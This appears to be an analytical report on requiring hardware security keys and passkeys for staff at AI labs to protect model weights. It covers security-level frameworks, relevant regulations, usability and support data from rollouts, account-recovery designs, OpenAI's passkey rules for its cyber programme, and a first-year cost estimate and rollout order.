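In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | What a security key contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | More than enough for sign-in |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Stops ordinary phishing |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Needed, along with two-party control and managed computers |
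| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Makes them use costlier methods |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Very little by itself |

The last column is an interpretation, because RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker it should withstand and lists measures as advice on how to reach it. Multi-factor authentication is among the basic measures. The top level is meant to withstand an attacker with roughly a thousand people and a billion dollars, who could bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

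Anthropic's ASL-3 overlaps with RAND's third level but covers fewer insiders. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The exclusion therefore covers anyone entitled to use the two-party procedure, while an employee without that right is still in scope. States that specifically target the company are also out of scope.

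The definition covers criminal groups but excludes employees who are entitled to request access and act alone, so it is unclear how it treats a group that steals such an employee's account. A group that wants the weights would naturally target one of these accounts. The sensible reading is that using a stolen account counts as an outside attack. Hardware keys are most useful against this kind of attack, but they offer no protection against the employee, who has a key and knows its PIN.

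### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity, but it doesn't name a sign-in method. The safety and security chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists multi-factor authentication among the measures against unauthorised network access. For stored weights that haven't been released, it calls for developers to explicitly authorise each person and program that needs access, enforce these authorisations through multi-factor authentication, and audit them at least every six months. Companies may use other measures if these achieve the same objectives.

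The code doesn't require the multi-factor authentication to be phishing-resistant. A password and a texted passcode count as multi-factor authentication in the ordinary sense, so a developer could apparently satisfy that item with a method that a relay attack defeats. But the code also requires security that suits the attackers a developer expects, and a regulator might reasonably decide that texted passcodes fall short of that.

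California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law lets developers choose these practices and doesn't mention multi-factor authentication. Developers must report theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an attacker stole a model by phishing an employee and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under this provision to report it.

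New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but doesn't prescribe a sign-in method.

| Rule | Status | What it requires for signing in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Nothing specific |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Multi-factor authentication of any kind, or an equivalent measure |
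| California SB 53 | Law | Nothing specific, but the developer must publish its security practices |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Nothing specific, but the developer must publish a safety framework |

US federal agencies have to use phishing-resistant sign-in for their own staff, so an official who reads a developer's published framework may be under a stricter sign-in rule than an engineer with access to the model weights. The publication requirements still have some force, because if a company's framework says that staff use hardware keys, California can penalise the company for not following it. The risk of a penalty also gives cautious legal departments a reason to write "multi-factor authentication" without specifying the kind.

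## What strict enforcement costs

The EU, Californian and New York rules let AI developers choose how their staff sign in, so each lab has to decide whether security keys are worth the expense. The keys themselves are a fairly small part of that expense, and most of it is staff time spent on enrolment, forgotten keys, software that can't use keys and more frequent sign-ins.

### Time spent signing in

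Google moved most of its staff from one-time codes to security keys in 2014 and 2015, before it made keys compulsory. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis et al., 2016) compared the two methods during the change. Over two days, 3% of sign-ins with a code failed, while none with a key did. Signing in with a key was also much faster, even though most of these employees got their codes from a USB device that typed the code when they touched it. The difference in speed may be because most of the new keys were tiny and stayed in the laptop, and the browser submitted the form automatically after the touch.

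Google helped to design the keys it was testing, and two days of sign-ins will overrepresent people who sign in often and have had the most practice. Google's staff signed in with a password and a touch of the key, without a PIN. A lab that wants to drop passwords has to ask for a PIN or fingerprint, which could take longer.

Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski (2025), in *From TOTPs to Security Keys*, tested that arrangement at a medium-sized German IT company. In spring 2024, 34 employees used a password and an app code for one week, then security keys for four weeks, two with a PIN and two with a fingerprint.

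| Method | Average time, measured | Average time, as employees estimated it | Employees satisfied with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and app code | 21.6 seconds | 26.3 seconds | 21% |
| Key with PIN | 19.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 59% |
| Key with fingerprint | 16.5 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 70% |

The differences in measured time were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. Employees still believed that the keys had roughly halved the time. The keys that Lang and colleagues timed took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to produce a signature, so people spend nearly all of the 20 seconds finding the key, typing the PIN and dealing with pop-up windows. Ten employees in the German study complained that the operating system asked them every time which kind of passkey to use.

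Saving time is therefore a weak reason to buy keys. But neither study found any sign that keys slow people down, a common worry before a rollout.

### Support and uptake

At Google, codes generated more support requests per employee than security keys did in every period with data. Requests about keys rose slightly as more people received them, then fell. The support department estimated that switching from codes to keys saved thousands of hours a year. More than 50,000 employees had keys, so a saving of 5,000 hours would be only about six minutes per employee.

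GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* gives figures from a much larger rollout, covering the first year of GitHub's 2FA requirement, from early 2023 to early 2024. The figures include every 2FA method GitHub accepts, even text messages, so they show the burden of requiring a second factor of any kind.

Nearly 95% of the contributors whom GitHub required to adopt 2FA in 2023 complied. Support tickets about 2FA fell by a third even though many more people were using it, which GitHub credits to the design work it did beforehand. Account recoveries that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%. More than three quarters of recovery requests now arrive through a form on the site that collects the details and automatically checks for signs of risk.

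GitHub also asks users to test their 2FA 28 days after they set it up. It reports that this check helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost method before they got locked out. A lab could do the same with little effort by asking everyone to sign in with their second key a month after enrolment. Otherwise, some people will lose their first key and only then discover that the second never worked.

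GitHub blocks people who don't comply, which probably explains much of the 95%. Voluntary schemes can have far lower uptake. *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* (Lassak, Pan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 security managers, vendors and experts, mostly in Germany and the United States. At one organisation, uptake had not passed 65% after a year. The manager blamed employees' mistrust of a government-affiliated employer, and technical faults that locked some of them out early on. At another company, a group of staff ignored their keys until the company made them mandatory.

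In a lab of 500 people, 65% uptake would leave 175 people using codes that a relay attack can steal, and an attacker needs only one of those codes. By then the lab would have paid for nearly the whole programme. Even GitHub's 95% would leave 25 people using codes, so a voluntary stage makes sense only if it has an end date.

### Software that can't use keys

Lassak and colleagues asked 18 of their interviewees to rate possible obstacles from 0 (no obstacle) to 2 (a major one). Being unable to eliminate passwords entirely had the highest average, 1.20, followed by friction for users at 1.18. The lack of a standard fallback and poor support in mobile browsers each averaged 1.06, and the cost of implementation averaged only 0.76. The interviews took place between November 2022 and April 2023, and browser support has improved since then.

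Passwords remain in use mainly for older software, which eight of the interviewees mentioned. Identity providers connect easily to modern cloud services but often not to a program that a company bought 20 years ago. At the German IT company, the virtual private network and several customers' systems still required a password and code during the trial. Twelve employees complained about the number of separate logins. Six preferred the keys but would rather have gone back to passwords and codes everywhere than switch between methods.

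A lab can replace such a program or put it behind a gateway, a server that lets people through only after they sign in at the identity provider with a key. Behind a gateway, the program still asks for its own password, but a phisher who has that password can't reach the login page. For each program, engineers have to change the network, test the result and fix whatever breaks.

Whatever remains needs an exception, and exceptions tend to last. It helps to give each one a named owner and an expiry date, and to keep the exempted system away from anything that can reach the weights. People may need exceptions too. Eight employees in the German study had trouble with the fingerprint sensor, and for one of them it failed most of the time. A PIN solved this, but it wouldn't help someone who can't easily handle a small device. For that person, a passkey in the laptop's security chip may be better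 than an exemption from phishing-resistant sign-in.

Smaller practical problems are easier to plan for. Six employees ran short of USB ports, and some had a key with the wrong connector for their laptop or phone. An interviewee at a global company found it hard to get keys to staff in other countries. Another company told staff to lock their keys away, but most ignored the rule.

Some companies use employees' phones to avoid buying security keys. Büttner and Gruschka count phones as free, compared with $30 to more than $100 for a key, but one consultant told Lassak and colleagues that Californian law makes employers reimburse staff who have to use their own phones for work.

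### Getting people back in

Recovery from a lost key is the hardest part of the design. If the lab makes keys easy to replace, an attacker can phone the help desk and ask for one, but if replacement is very hard, some people will lose days of work or their account.

The simplest answer is a second key. Suppose people lose 5% of their keys each year. A lab with 500 staff and two keys each would lose 50 keys a year. If a replacement takes two weeks, the chance of losing the other key in the meantime is

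0.05 × 2/52 ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. Multiplied by 50 lost keys, that gives one complete lockout every ten years. The real number will be higher, because many people will keep both keys in the same bag. If one loss in ten takes both keys, there will be about five lockouts a year. The second key should therefore live somewhere else, such as a locked drawer at home.

Forgetting a key is much more common than losing one. One employee in the German study left the key behind and couldn't open the company's intranet. Another spent five minutes looking for theirs. Google's tiny keys mostly avoid this because they stay in the laptop. A thief who takes the laptop also gets the key, but still needs the PIN.

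People also forget PINs, especially when they normally use a fingerprint. Some employees in the study forgot theirs, had to reset their keys, and then needed help getting back into their accounts. The keys also reset themselves after eight wrong guesses.

If both keys are gone, the lab needs another way to establish who the person is. The costs and times below are rough estimates.

| Way back in | Cost to the lab | Wait | How an attacker could abuse it |
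|---|---|---|---|
| Second key | About $50 per person | Minutes, if the key is nearby | Steal the key and learn its PIN |
| Printed recovery codes | Almost nothing | Minutes | Ask for a code on a fake page, or photograph the sheet |
| Identity check in person | An hour of staff time | Hours, or days for remote staff | Bring forged documents, or bribe the checker |
| Identity check by video | Half an hour of staff time | Under an hour | Imitate the person's face and voice |
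| Sealed emergency account | A safe, keys and regular tests | About an hour | Get into the safe |

Printed recovery codes are cheap, but they bring back the weakness that the lab bought security keys to remove. They are safer if a code only starts a slow recovery process instead of unlocking the account immediately.

Video checks have become less reliable because software can now imitate a face and a voice during a live call. The help desk can call the employee back on a number it already has and ask their manager to join the call. Some companies send a one-time code to a colleague the employee chose in advance, who passes it on in person or by phone. Lassak and colleagues note that this fails if the colleague is away, that an impostor might talk the colleague into handing over the code, and that people may be ashamed to admit they lost the key.

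A lab can restore access in stages after someone loses a key. It could give a remote researcher her email and calendar back after a video check, but withhold access to model weights until someone has checked her identity in person. Most people who lose their keys could then work within the hour, while an impostor who fooled the help desk would still have to pass the in-person check to reach the weights.

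Sealed emergency accounts let administrators sign in and correct the identity provider's settings if a mistake there makes it reject every key in the company, including their own. The lab sets up two of these administrator accounts, which ordinary policy changes don't affect. Each has its own hardware key in a safe, with the PIN stored somewhere else, and any sign-in alerts the whole security team. Somebody should test the accounts every few months, because a forgotten PIN would make them useless.

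### OpenAI's Advanced Account Security

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) announced an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex, its coding agent. Anyone who turns it on must sign in with a passkey or security key. The setting disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. It also shortens sessions and alerts the user to each new login.

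According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, users need two passkeys or security keys to enrol, and at least one must work on more than one device. They must also save a set of single-use recovery keys. After a user enters a recovery key, the account stays locked for 48 hours. This delay will annoy people who have lost their passkeys or security keys, but it gives the owner two days to notice if a thief has used a recovery key.

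Under the strict setting, support staff can explain the options, but they can't reset a password or add a new key to restore access. For an ordinary account, OpenAI support staff may spend a few days verifying the person's identity and then allow a single login by email, but only once per account. An attacker gains nothing by deceiving support under the strict setting, but a user who loses all their keys and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

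Users can turn the setting off, which restores passwords, emailed codes and email recovery. OpenAI says they "may be asked" to complete a secure sign-in first. An intruder with a stolen session would have good reason to turn the setting off, and protection against that depends largely on how consistently OpenAI requires the sign-in.

Advanced Account Security was voluntary at first, but OpenAI soon required it for some users. The company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted security researchers use models that are better at hacking and refuse fewer requests. From 1 June 2026, individual members who used the most capable of these models had to turn the setting on, although a synced passkey was still enough to meet the requirement.

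The rule became stricter on 1 September, when individual members began to need a hardware-backed passkey, according to the FIDO Alliance. Members without one go back to default model access but can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Chong (2026) publicised the change on 9 July, less than eight weeks before it took effect, in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Chong is the chief executive of Yubico, which sells hardware security keys.

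The FIDO Alliance argues that hardware keys make compromised accounts harder to resell. This is reasonable, since a criminal might pay well for an account that has already passed OpenAI's identity checks, and a buyer abroad can't use a passkey that never leaves the owner's device. But a dishonest owner could still mail the key to the buyer, or sign in and run the buyer's requests.

Under the April terms, organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on includes phishing-resistant authentication. The terms don't mention hardware, so a company whose staff use synced passkeys could apparently attest to this truthfully, while a freelance researcher has to own a hardware key. OpenAI also has to trust that the organisation's attestation is true.

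In *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the technology advisory firm Forrester makes several criticisms of the rule, the first being that it interferes with automation. If every request from a program required someone to touch the hardware key, nobody could run the cyber models in an automated job. If a touch is needed only once, a thief can steal the resulting session or key and use it without the hardware. This second problem applies to every service that issues access tokens, although Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI. The usual remedy, short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, would work here too.

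Forrester also cites the cost of buying, shipping and replacing keys, which members pay. Yubico sells OpenAI's users a discounted pack of two and handles payments, returns and refunds. Users can also use any other FIDO key, so a researcher who already owns one may not have to buy another.

Availability is a more serious objection, because a researcher who can't buy a key in her country can't use the models. The discounted pack first went on sale in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Yubico (2026) extended the offer to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, on the day the rule took effect. Most of the world is still excluded, although other suppliers may deliver there.

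People with limited dexterity or poor eyesight may also struggle with small keys. Lang and colleagues report that visually impaired employees at Google used them successfully, but they have no data on people who find it hard to insert or touch a key. An individual member who can't use a key has no obvious alternative under OpenAI's rule.

Forrester would prefer software passkeys synchronised by a password manager. These would be cheaper and easier for many members, but they would bring back the synced private keys that the September rule is meant to exclude.

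### A first-year budget for 500 people

No published study breaks the cost down for an AI lab, so the budget below is an estimate. The budget is for a lab that has 500 staff, 200 of them remote, and already has an identity provider and managed laptops. It is based on a cost of $100 per hour of staff time, including overheads, and 220 working days a year. The price of a key is within Büttner and Gruschka's range, and the 20-second sign-in comes from the German study. The other figures are guesses that a lab should replace with its own.

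| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent sign-ins | Two extra per person per day, 20 seconds each | $122,000 |
| Older software | Ten programs, 80 hours of engineering each | $80,000 |
| Keys | Two per person and 100 spares, at $50 | $55,000 |
| Enrolment | 45 minutes per person, plus 15 minutes of support | $50,000 |
| Planning, testing and instructions | 400 hours | $40,000 |
| Forgotten keys and PINs | One incident per person, 45 minutes including support | $37,500 |
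| Shipping | 200 parcels at $25 | $5,000 |
| Lost keys | 50, one hour each, with replacements from the spares | $5,000 |
| Complete lockouts | Five, ten hours each including identity checks | $5,000 |
| Exceptions | 20, with half an hour of review every quarter | $4,000 |
| Emergency accounts | $1,200 for keys and safes, and eight hours of testing | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$405,500** |

This comes to about $811 per person. Only about $61,000 of the total goes to suppliers, and the rest is staff time. Sign-ins and older software make up half the total, and the keys make up 14%. If an hour of staff time costs $200, which is more realistic for machine-learning researchers, the total rises to about $750,000 and the keys' share falls to 7%.

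The most expensive item, at $122,000, comes from shorter sessions and new sign-ins before sensitive actions. Strict policies usually require both, and they would take time with codes too. A lab that introduced keys without changing its sessions would avoid this cost entirely. If the small time savings in the German study are real, it would also gain between $6,000 and $16,000 a year from faster sign-ins, assuming one sign-in a day.

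At the other extreme, requiring everyone to sign in again every hour, as Anthropic does for privileged cloud identities, would add seven sign-ins per person a day and cost about $428,000, more than everything in the table combined. Limiting the rule to 50 people who can reach the weights would reduce this to $43,000. Twenty seconds per sign-in is probably too high for someone who only has to touch a key already in the laptop, but covering 50 people instead of 500 would cut the cost by 90% however long each sign-in takes.

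The estimate for older software is the least certain, since a young company may have two such programs and an old one may have 50. The price of keys matters less. At $30 each, the total falls by $22,000, and at $100 it rises by $55,000. Yubico's *YubiKey as a Service* offers a subscription with discounts on replacement and backup keys, which spreads the expense over time but doesn't reduce the larger costs. If a flaw in the keys' chips forced the lab to replace them all, the lab would spend at least another $50,000 and have to repeat most of the enrolment work.

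In the second year, running costs would be about $175,000, plus keys and enrolment for new staff. The table leaves out what the lab already spends on supporting one-time codes, so the net cost is somewhat lower. If Google's saving of "thousands of hours" means about 5,000, the equivalent saving for 500 people is 50 hours, or $5,000.

Sellers of keys and their industry group present the costs more favourably. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkey Deployment in the Enterprise* (2025) found that companies in the United States and the United Kingdom reported lower costs and higher productivity after introducing passkeys. Key makers have an interest in that result, since they belong to the alliance and sell to the companies. The answers are also opinions from people who had already chosen passkeys and were unlikely to call their own spending a waste.

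Return-on-investment studies that key makers publish or pay for need the same caution. Their results depend mostly on how much a break-in would cost and how many the keys would prevent, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. In the budget above, if a serious break-in costs $10 million, the keys pay for themselves in the first year by reducing its yearly probability by about four percentage points. If it costs $50 million, a reduction of less than one point is enough. An author can therefore produce almost any return by choosing the cost of a break-in. The calculation is harder still for a lab with unreleased weights, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

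### Whom to enrol first

Most companies introduce passkeys in stages. According to the security company Kaspersky, they typically start with staff who have access to intellectual property (39%), system administrators (39%) and senior executives (34%). GitHub also began with the users whose accounts could do the most damage.

A lab that switches everyone on the same day avoids a long period in which some people use keys and others use codes, but it has to finish all its preparations first. Suppose these take 12 weeks, mainly because of older software, and 50 people have administrator rights or access to weights. If each account has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one of the 50 is taken over during those 12 weeks is about 21%. If the lab gives these people keys within two weeks, the chance of a takeover before they switch is about 4%.

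Starting with the 50 doesn't have to delay anyone else, because work on the older software can continue in the meantime. The lab also needs less support at any one time. The budget includes 125 hours of support staff time for enrolment. Finishing in one day would take 16 support staff, but two working on it half-time could finish in about three weeks.

Within the first group, the help desk and identity provider administrators should come first, even before researchers with access to weights, because they can reset other people's accounts. The next to enroll should be the people who can request or approve access to weights, those who maintain the build system, and those who publish the lab's models. Executives without such access can wait for their department's turn, although attackers often target them and enrolling them early may encourage others to follow.

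One manager told Lassak and colleagues that piloting keys only with colleagues in the technology department had been a mistake, because their experience didn't match everyone else's. The manager advised training people in very small groups and moving one department at a time, since each has its own software and its own problems. A lab can therefore include a few people from finance or recruitment in the first weeks to find later problems early, even though their accounts matter less.

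Each stage of the rollout needs a date on which codes stop working for the group it covers. Until then, a downgrade attack still works even on people who have had a key for months. Announcing the dates well in advance, along with the only address where staff should enrol, makes it harder for a caller to pass off a fake enrolment page as part of the rollout.
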